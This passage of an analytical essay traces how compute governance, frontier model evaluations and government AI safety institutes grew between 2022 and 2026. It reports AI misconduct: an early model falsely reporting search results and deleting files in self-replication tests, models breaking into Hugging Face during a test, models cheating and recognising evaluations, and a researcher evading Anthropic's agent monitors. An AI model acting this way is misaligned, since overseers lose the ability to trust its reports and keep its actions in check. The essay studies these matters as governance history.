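Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own, saying on 30 November 2026 that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for government audits. Eastland reported the change in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* the same week that senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about export controls.

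Location checks would show only where a chip is. They could not switch it off, and they would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that is legally in a Malaysian data centre.

### American chip rules in late 2026

US policy has tightened and loosened several times since 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and also restricted exports of model weights, a model's trained parameters. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

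A year after the Diffusion Rule appeared, BIS relaxed the limits on chip sales to China. It agreed to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters had to meet conditions on testing, security and American supply. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and by late November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the chips there.

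BIS finally regulated rented computing power on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

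The limit for remote access equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is roughly 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use in training. If a third of this capacity does useful work, as OpenAI assumed in 2018, training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would take nearly five years. The BIS limit is therefore well below what a company needs to train a large frontier model quickly.

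Remote access to AI chips is a large part of the problem. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

Congress may go further. By early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation beyond the H200. The Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

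### Which parts would have happened anyway?

The US government was restricting China's access to chips before safety researchers had much influence. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that China's leaders saw April 2018 as the decisive moment for their semiconductor strategy, because the United States imposed extremely strict export controls that month. OpenAI published its chart a month later. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes how the first Trump administration then tried to cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei's supply of semiconductors. The Dutch government had also effectively blocked ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling them to China by never approving a licence.

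Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the Biden administration's reasons for the October 2022 controls were China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, its military use of AI, and human rights abuses. These reasons did not depend on arguments about AI safety.

Yet people from CSET had joined the government. Jason Matheny, the think tank's founder, had gone to the White House, and Khan had joined the National Security Council. In the spring of 2022, Matheny and a colleague, Tarun Chhabra, raised AI chips over breakfast with Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with making the policy happen. The article says that scholars often join governments but rarely see their ideas put into action so quickly. Estevez recalled arguing constantly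 with Chhabra, though not about the general direction.

Safety researchers can't take credit for all of CSET's influence, either. Few of its staff worked on AI out of concern for the very long term, as came up in the discussion of Clarke's 2022 headcount. Many people who did have that concern only watched as the US issued new export rules in October 2022. One of them summarised the rules in a hurried forum post, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, and listed open questions about what they meant for catastrophic risk.

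Washington would most likely have imposed further limits on Chinese chipmaking even without this group, probably within a few years. The group seems to have affected the timing and the focus on AI. It is hard to say more because most of the people who could describe the decision took part in it.

Concern about the Chinese military, however, gives officials little reason to set compute thresholds for American companies' models. AI governance researchers were the ones who argued for tying oversight to training compute. The same goes for Shavit's verification scheme.

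Chip tracking falls somewhere in between. Safety-minded specialists such as Grunewald explained how it could work, and Congress took it up as an answer to smuggling. Its sudden progress in late 2026 owes a lot to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive resigned for 11 days in November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes how sponsors of the bills used the affair to press for passage. All three bills were already in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but the sponsors had lost a similar measure the year before, when Nvidia lobbied it out of that year's defence bill.

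Compute governance has filled up most in the areas that national-security officials wanted. The American threshold for domestic developers lasted about 15 months, while the export controls have stayed in place through two administrations. The new chip law is extensive, but it barely addresses the risk of an accident at an American AI company.

### If training gets cheaper

Compute rules work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. Wiblin pressed Heim on this in 2023. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a system that needs a supercomputer now might need only a home computer in a decade or two. If that happens, tracking every dangerous collection of chips would be impractical and very intrusive.

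If the compute required for a given level of ability halved every year, matching Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at first, 1.9 × 10^25 after one year and 0.95 × 10^25 after two, which is below the EU's threshold. After five years it would take a thirty-second of the original amount, so the 750-chip cluster that would have needed nearly five years at first could do it in about eight weeks.

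Heim accepted much of this. He told Wiblin and Harris that if a new algorithm let everyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone, he would have a hard time governing such systems. But he pointed out that efficiency also helps those with the most chips. A company with a hundred times as much compute can use the same algorithm to train something better, so the most capable models would still come from a few developers. Governments could keep regulating those developers, and the best models could help defend against misuse of the weaker ones everyone else had. He also thought that compute in the largest training runs, which was doubling every six months, was growing faster than efficiency.

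In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained on about 2,000 chips, while OpenAI's chief executive was talking of 100,000. Many commentators concluded that compute no longer mattered and that export controls had failed. Heim, who admitted he might be biased because he works on compute, called this the wrong conclusion about a fairly predictable event. According to Asianet Newsable, a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. If so, the model is an example of weak enforcement as well as efficient training.

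Heim's reply works better for some rules than for others. An export control meant to keep China behind the leading American companies can still work when training gets cheaper, because it limits how many chips China has relative to them. A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP can follow the frontier if regulators keep updating it. But if the aim is to stop anyone from ever training a model that can help design a biological weapon, compute rules can only delay this, as Heim acknowledged when he described compute governance as buying time. Using better models to defend against weaker ones also assumes that defenders will be ready to use them, and Heim did not claim to know how that would work.

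### Work that is still short of people

Many people now work on writing export rules, but few work on enforcing them. BIS has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer, and has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. The November 2026 rule adds to its work. Data centres that already rent covered computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, and BIS will review applications case by case. Exporters will also have to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, and someone will have to examine those records.

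People who understand hardware well are also scarce. Grunewald reported in 80,000 Hours' guide that nobody working on existential risk was an expert in certain aspects of AI hardware, and that even one knowledgeable person could add a lot. Such expertise generally takes years of studying or working with hardware. Grunewald was less sure that the field needed many more experts, or that the demand would last five years.

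Location checks and other features built into chips are useful only if a determined government cannot defeat them, so they depend on good security engineering. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that policymakers love hardware solutions and expect them to just work, but that computer security is "terrible". He wanted designers to use existing, well-tested mechanisms where possible, and said that even those needed more research. The people best able to do this research can earn far more at a chip company.

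Fewer people work on monitoring domestic AI developers, and such monitoring has less political support. A company that keeps its chips in the United States can comply with every export rule without telling the government what it is training. 80,000 Hours suggests developing ways for governments to check how companies use chips without exposing private data, and Heim asked engineers in his 2025 speech to do more work on verification.

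## How did frontier model evaluations fill up?

A company's chip count gives some idea of how large a model it could train, but finding out what the model can do requires testing. AI researchers were already testing models in 2022, mostly for faults other than dangerous abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, lists existing tests for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text. It proposes adding tests for abilities that could do extreme harm, such as hacking, manipulating people in conversation or giving usable instructions for a terrorist attack. By then, one small team had spent most of a year on such tests, which people in the field call "evals".

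### Too few applicants

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She started one alone, inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) asked for 3 to 10 contractors to join the 3 or 4 contractors and interns she already had. On 9 September she was still looking for contractors and also advertised for a researcher and an engineer.

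These advertisements seem to be the first public statements that too few people were testing models for dangerous capabilities. They came two years after Dafoe called AI governance neglected, and they concern one team's vacancies, so they are weak evidence about the whole area. Barnes (2023) made a broader claim in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk to effective altruists. Her team had no capacity to study models that could help someone make a bioweapon, or chatbots that could push millions of users in one direction, and she wanted more people and groups to work on such dangers.

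The team had received few applications. Some people told Barnes they had stayed away because they assumed she already had enough candidates, even though very few people were working in the area.

Barnes didn't claim to be the only one testing models for dangerous properties. Others mostly used automated benchmarks that gave a cheap, quick score, while her team did slow tests by hand. A university lab in Valencia was also interested in similar questions. "Neglected" here mostly meant short of skills. Other people in AI governance at around this time thought the area lacked engineers, people who understood how models might go wrong, and people with experience negotiating agreements between companies.

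### What the first tests involved

The team first asked whether people could get a model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. Barnes chose this question because in many routes to catastrophe, the model spreads across the internet at some stage. Testing for this also required less specialist knowledge than testing for biological weapons, she told TIME.

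A language model only produces text, so the researchers wrote a small program that turned the text into actions. The model could run code on a server, start a new copy of itself with a smaller task, or write down its reasoning. The researchers then gave it subtasks it would need to complete to survive on its own, such as writing a convincing phishing message, renting a server and installing a copy of itself there, or improving the program that gave it these tools.

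Barnes showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the most capable public models at the time, attempting the last of these. It sensibly delegated the first step to a copy of itself, which searched the code for a particular feature. The search returned no matches. The copy checked the results file and found it blank, but still reported matches and made up a summary for the first copy to use. The model also tended to delete all the files on its own server.

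People had to do much of the work. When the model's next step would have been a crime, a researcher made up a plausible response so the test could continue. Researchers also corrected some of the model's mistakes to see how far it was from success. They considered it close if it finished the task after three corrections, but not if five new kinds of failure appeared.

Barnes admitted that this made the tests expensive and subjective. She worried more about the subjectivity, because a company might not trust an auditor with so much discretion. She thought a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a potentially catastrophic model should spend at least a few percent of that on checking it.

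The team also tested Anthropic's Claude and, before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4. Barnes published more information about both tests on 19 March 2023. ARC regarded the exercise largely as practice. The tests did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and their most important omission was probably fine-tuning, which is further training on the task being tested. Without it, a tester can wrongly conclude that a model lacks abilities when it has only not learned to use them.

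A commenter on *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* recalled that his team started working on dangerous-capability tests in 2022. He said at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them, and everyone agreed that it would. Almost three years later, he was sad that fine-tuning for specific tasks was still not the norm.

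### How company policies created work for testers

Barnes wanted companies to make commitments that depended on test results. She thought a company would release a catastrophic model either because it wrongly believed the model was safe or because it feared that a competitor would release something worse. A good test would correct the false belief. If every company agreed to take the same precautions once a model failed, the test would also ease some of the competitive pressure. Companies that doubted the danger could sign without giving up much, because they did not expect their models to reach the threshold soon.

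OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later published policies of this kind. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by the London testing organisation Apollo Research, shows how much work these policies require. Under OpenAI's 2024 Preparedness Framework, the company could release a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. To score a model, somebody has to design a test for each kind of risk in the policy, run the tests on each new model, and decide what the results mean. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it could release the model. Anthropic put its Claude 3 models at the second level of its own scale, and most of the demanding precautions begin at the third.

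Each part of evaluating a frontier model takes skilled people. Apollo estimated that a single set of high-quality tests could occupy a small research team full time for several months, and that running the tests might be only 10% of the total effort.

The number of assessments also multiplies. Suppose five companies each release three models a year and check every model for four kinds of risk:

5 companies × 3 models × 4 risks = 60 assessments a year

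If each company adds one release and one kind of risk, the total rises to 5 × 4 × 5 = 100, which is two thirds more work.

Barnes's organisation helped create this demand. It separated from ARC in December 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR prototyped the idea that developers should increase their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. In a July interview for AXRP, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she described METR's policy work as specifying what precautions different test results call for and how companies or governments might write rules around them. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), it was still helping companies with their policies a year later, and its staff had contributed to a standard for what companies should disclose about the rigour of their tests.

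The policies spread quickly. By early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, Google DeepMind had promised one, and Barnes told TIME that Meta, Cohere and Mistral had none. In November, *Declare and Justify* (2024) described evaluations as a large component of the safety plans at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A company can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new policy still requires tests, but it commits Anthropic to less if the results are worrying.

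### People and money from 2022 to 2026

METR grew from Barnes and 3 or 4 contractors and interns in September 2022 to 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME profiled it. In November 2026 it listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff, which is at least 60% more people than in early 2024.

Hiring has become easier too. Barnes once had to persuade people that she needed them, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" for recent hires, who include graduates of top PhD programmes.

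Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023 and received an early grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Within a year of its launch, it also had a contract with the British government's AI safety institute to develop tests for deception. Also in 2023, Open Philanthropy called for proposals for benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. This let academics and other outsiders get paid to build tests without joining METR or Apollo.

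METR received its first large grant in 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, awarded about $38 million to Canary, a joint project of METR and the think tank RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, an automated summary of METR's announcement.

Apollo Research found it easier to recruit good people than to secure dependable funding. In December 2024, it reported that it had hired five more full-time staff in six months and that its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer (Apollo Research, 2024). But its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising, and it was still looking for donors who would make recurring commitments of at least a million dollars.

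Thirteen months later, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing too quickly for a non-profit to meet. It became a public benefit corporation, a company whose purposes include a stated public good, and raised its first round of investment. Investors offered more than it wanted to take, though it did not publish the amount.

More organisations now evaluate frontier models. In early 2024, TIME described METR as the only safety-testing organisation that partnered with leading AI companies. By the end of that year, Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and beginning to work with Amazon and Microsoft. EquiStamp and Gray Swan sell evaluations commercially. That makes at least four outside organisations, not counting RAND, academics, government testers or the companies' own teams.

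By the end of 2024, frontier model evaluation had dedicated organisations, funding, paid jobs and a place in company policy, so it had filled up about two years after Barnes was struggling to find contractors. A few specialists wrote the tests and helped write the policies before most of the legal duties came, whereas in compute governance export controls arrived while there were still only a couple of dozen safety-minded specialists.

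### Laws and evaluators inside companies

Governments began relying on tests early. In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included testing new models for the ability to copy themselves, the ability Barnes had started with. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of particularly powerful models to test them, and the Act's code of practice also calls for outside evaluators. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

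American states have gone further on audits. California has a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The two measures should affect the job market differently, because a registry helps a company find an auditor, while a requirement means it must hire one even when the result may be embarrassing. Anyone starting a two-year training course in late 2026 would finish at about the time the Illinois requirement begins.

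The newest source of demand is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Apollo Research argued in late September that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

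METR had already run a similar test in the spring of 2026, when one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR's report adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model that reasons in writing that monitors can read would therefore have found it much harder to evade them.

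METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk report it published in May. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR now thinks that regularly assessing a company is much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

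On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would work for four months across training, testing and internal use of models, a total of 24 person-months if all six work full time. Keeping six evaluators permanently inside each of the five companies METR has run pilots with (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) would take 30 people, about as many as METR's whole technical and operations staff. If the September pledges turn into permanent arrangements, existing organisations can't staff them without hiring heavily or dropping other work.

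### The evals gap

If only headcount had grown, a newcomer would probably add much less than before. Under the logarithmic model, someone joining a team of 32 adds about a sixth as much as someone joining a team of five. But there is good evidence that the amount of useful work has grown too.

In its November 2024 essay, Apollo described a gap between the tests that policies and laws assumed and the tests that existed. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", but nobody had specified what these were, so evaluators had to guess what to test. Anthropic was still defining the thresholds that would trigger its fourth level of precautions, which meant that nobody could have finished the tests for them. Where tests did exist, they covered only a few of the ways in which a model could cause harm. Apollo reported a consensus among the developers,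 academics and officials it had spoken to that the tests were spot checks and could not support a rigorous assessment. (It based this on informal conversations, as it acknowledged.)

Tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, became a popular measure of how well models program and a stand-in for their ability to act autonomously. People later found that many of the problems were badly specified or impossible to solve. Software engineers checked a subset by hand, which became SWE-bench Verified. This subset still had errors, though Apollo presented it as the fix. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited contained faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole subset is probably lower.

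All of this is harder because no one has a principled way to measure how hard a tester tried to bring out a model's abilities. A model may fail a test because the tester didn't try hard enough. Apollo compared this with jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into answering harmful requests. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to trick, but users manage it within hours or days.

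Apollo sells evaluations and was raising money when it published the essay, so it had an interest in saying that more were needed. But others with different interests agreed. OpenAI's test developers told TIME that they were at an early stage, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said that "the evals are not ready".

Apollo thought more people, money and time could close the gap. It recommended that donors and governments pay for developing tests as well as running them, and pointed out that companies had little reason to pay while testing was voluntary.

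### Time, cost and access in 2026

By July 2026, testers' complaints had shifted to limited time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to examine a model before its release, down from weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and they reached its request limit before they could finish a large test.

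More staff would not help much with this unless the company also provided more time and access. If a testing period shrinks from 15 working days to three, a team needs five times as many people to put in the same hours. But if the connection allows only a fixed number of requests, the extra people mostly wait for one another.

Costs have also risen. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly 6% to 12% of METR's share of the Audacious grant.

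Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gave a more general reason for high costs. Newer models perform better the longer they run, so finding out the most a model can do is expensive. He estimated that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year. But the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so an evaluation that cost $1 million in computing one year could cost about $1,100 to $111,000 the next. Evaluators who wait for the price to drop, though, will learn about an ability only after many other people can afford to use it.

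The models are also harder to test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Better methods might solve this, and an additional researcher working on them could be very valuable. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organisation's first priority is research into why models come to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Tests of current models now come second, because they can't show what the next generation will do.

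Only part of the area is crowded. Organisations now attract plenty of applicants, so a capable generalist is easier to replace than in 2023. Another person running standard tests through a shared connection would add little. But few people can design a test that an advanced model can't recognise as a test, or could work inside an AI company and understand its monitoring systems, and demand for them is growing.

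### Easy to start, hard to do well

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that much of this work is done because something must be done and an evaluation is something. He asks whether an evaluation measures its subject with scientific rigour, gives useful information at many levels of ability rather than only near one threshold, covers an ability that clearly worries people, and prompts a useful response. He says he often sees proposals that fail all four tests.

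Ngo also thinks evaluation research is unusually easy to start, which hides how much evaluations vary in quality. He expects a few to be far better than the rest, as in most of science. If he is right, counting people or published tests exaggerates how much useful work the field is doing, and the evals gap can persist even as the number of evaluators grows.

One reader disputed the third criterion. Ngo had said that tests of whether AI can automate AI research alarm only people who already fear a catastrophe. The reader thought many others would start to worry once such automation picked up, because the danger would seem less like science fiction.

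METR's best-known work does well on the second criterion. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure works for both weak and strong models, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the graph of the results as an obsession across the industry. But people have to keep making harder tasks for it. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

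Ngo also expected product releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to lead to more action than evaluations would. In September 2026, Apollo based its argument for embedded evaluators on the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, which fits his prediction.

### Political support

Evaluations have been easy for politicians to accept because they seem scientific and cost the industry little. Soon after OpenAI released o1, Leicht warned in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that this support was fragile. Several prominent testing organisations had the same funders as the policy groups campaigning for mandatory tests, so opponents could say that these groups were lobbying for their allies' jobs. Leicht cited Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill while he was involved with Gray Swan. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thought it had already reduced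 support for the bill.

He also saw a problem with publicity. "The model schemed" makes almost as good a headline if it happened in 1% of trials as if it happened in half. Developers can benefit from alarming results because they make a product seem powerful. From the same result, people already worried about scheming conclude that the model can scheme, while sceptics point out that the testers prompted it to.

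Leicht proposed separating the organisations that perform tests from those that argue for making them compulsory. METR and Apollo have responded differently to conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment for assessing companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It requires staff to sell any financial interests in the companies whose systems it tests, and its donors now include large general foundations such as Pew and Packard. Apollo has moved towards the commercial model Leicht favoured. But it has not made the separation he wanted, because it still has a governance team that develops policy, and it opened a Washington office in 2026.

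Testers still depend on AI companies under both approaches. Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies give access voluntarily. In 2024 Painter had told TIME that METR's work was better understood as research collaboration than as outside oversight, and Barnes said it would be better if governments required access.

### Tests without enforcement

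Leicht's last concern was that people learn to ignore test results that repeatedly have no consequences. When he wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass specific tests before its release, and companies were publishing worrying results and releasing the models anyway. If such a model then causes no harm, sceptics can cite it the next time evaluators warn of a danger. He wanted each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, though he thought a neutral body might be better placed than the testers to make it.

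Others think the damage is greater. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that evaluators could be complicit in "safetywashing" by lending credibility to dangerous development. Hendrycks said in the same article that testing had distracted people from "real governance things", such as making companies liable for harm. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI object that evaluations let a company continue until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. They think the company should have to show that its research is safe, and they want donors to stop funding evaluations altogether.

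Barnes agreed with much of this. She told TIME that the best course would be to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the risks better, and that evaluations should not be the only safety work. But that option was not available, and she thought a flawed testing plan that a company could improve was better than none.

Other defenders of evaluations point out that legislators find it easier to require something that already exists. If trained evaluators and working methods are available, legislators only have to make their use compulsory. Otherwise, they have to create an agency and hope it can work out the technical details. The EU's rules and Illinois's audit duty give this argument some support, since somebody will need to know how to carry out the obligations they create. The argument would be stronger if an outside evaluator's findings had clearly forced a company to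 hold back a model.

The critics dispute how much good evaluations do (k in the logarithmic model), which can't be determined from the number of people already working on them. Someone who thinks companies will keep ignoring the results has little reason to join even a small field, while someone who expects audits to become compulsory has more reason to join and to learn auditing skills before the requirements take effect.

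## How did governments come to run AI safety institutes?

Evaluators outside government can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so Barnes wanted governments to require access. A year before she left OpenAI, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had already proposed a role for governments in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments themselves to continually measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials would notice changes.

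Whittlestone and Clark argued that officials kept finding out about new uses of AI too late. Facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before governments had the tools to scrutinise them. Governments mostly got their information by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. But AI researchers publish plenty of information that officials could track, including benchmark scores, papers and the amount of compute that projects use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and, in 2019, published large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do this kind of testing continuously.

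They also wanted governments to do much of the work themselves. Contractors could help, but in-house staff would know what policymakers needed, could advise other departments, and would make governments less dependent on outsiders. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, and mentioned a new team or even a new department as a more ambitious option.

In a footnote to this proposal, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should look only at what an ordinary customer could see, and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. But today's AI safety institutes test models before release, using access that ordinary customers don't have. Many of the suggested pilots also had nothing to do with catastrophe, such as one to find out which groups AI datasets leave out.

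### Did anyone call the area neglected?

Whittlestone and Clark said that governments weren't doing this monitoring, not that too few people were working on it. In January 2022, Clarke listed government monitoring as an example of policy work in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* and linked to Whittlestone and Clark's paper. He called the whole field very small but didn't single out government monitoring. A commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation.

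There seems to be no dated claim that this area was neglected, comparable to Heim's for compute research or Barnes's for evaluations. The idea was probably too undefined to appear on a list of neglected areas. People could say that governments understood too little about AI, but no such institutes existed yet, so nobody could count their staff.

The closest thing to a count comes from a report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived to lead the new British taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. By this measure, the area was almost completely neglected. But Hogarth published the figure in September, in a report that was also meant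 to recruit staff, and by then the government had already committed £100 million.

### From a growth policy to a safety institute

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about economic growth. It promised "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of AI in public services, and said the taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure and public procurement. Safety appears throughout, but largely as a condition for public trust. The next day, Pieters (2023) concluded in a forum post, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the main motive was to speed up growth.

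By 7 September, the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth was describing its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. He said a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The taskforce had changed its main purpose in under five months, without a new law or budget.

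One person, Matt Clifford, connects the taskforce to the 2021 paper. Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, advised ministers on the taskforce until they found a chair, and later represented the prime minister in preparations for an international summit. Whittlestone and Clark had thanked him for discussing their work and commenting on drafts. So the idea had reached someone who later had influence, but this doesn't show that the paper caused the decision.

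The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, credits it with two results: nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the British government turned the taskforce into a longer-term AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Less than two years earlier, the commenter on Clarke's post had doubted that AI governance ideas ever got this far.

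### How Britain hired researchers

Hogarth measured the taskforce's expertise by adding up its members' years of frontier AI experience. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to more than 50 after 11 weeks, then to 150 in November and 168 in January 2024. A small team of senior people can score high on this measure, since one researcher with ten years' experience counts as much as ten with one year each. Headcount is easier to interpret, and the institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024.

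The government could not match company salaries. In a progress report quoted by Computer Weekly, the taskforce said it would "compete on mission" instead, by offering researchers places on the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. Several other things made the offer attractive:

- **Access:** Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and the prime minister's data science team was helping to supply computing power.
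- **Flexible terms:** Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger came from Cambridge for six months to help set up the research programme, and the founders of a non-profit joined on secondment.
- **Well-known names:** Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit where Barnes started her testing team, sat on the advisory board.
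- **Political backing:** Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director came from the prime minister's private office.

The taskforce also drew on outside expertise. Its first partners included Barnes's team, RAND and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. By February 2024, the institute had more than 20 partner organisations.

Early hires helped attract later ones. In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might find some good people but would perhaps never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about seven months later. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, had already joined.

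The institute grew more slowly than planned at first. Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from shortly before a second summit, held in Seoul that May, put the number at just over 30. By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026).

Many of the senior recruits came from the small group of people already working on AI safety. They had learned to do technical research or AI policy work elsewhere, before any AI safety institute existed, and were available when a government suddenly needed them.

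### The institutes that followed

Other governments copied the British model quickly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024. Japan set one up in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, Canada announced C$50 million for a new institute, and France had a centre for AI evaluation. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, after that count.

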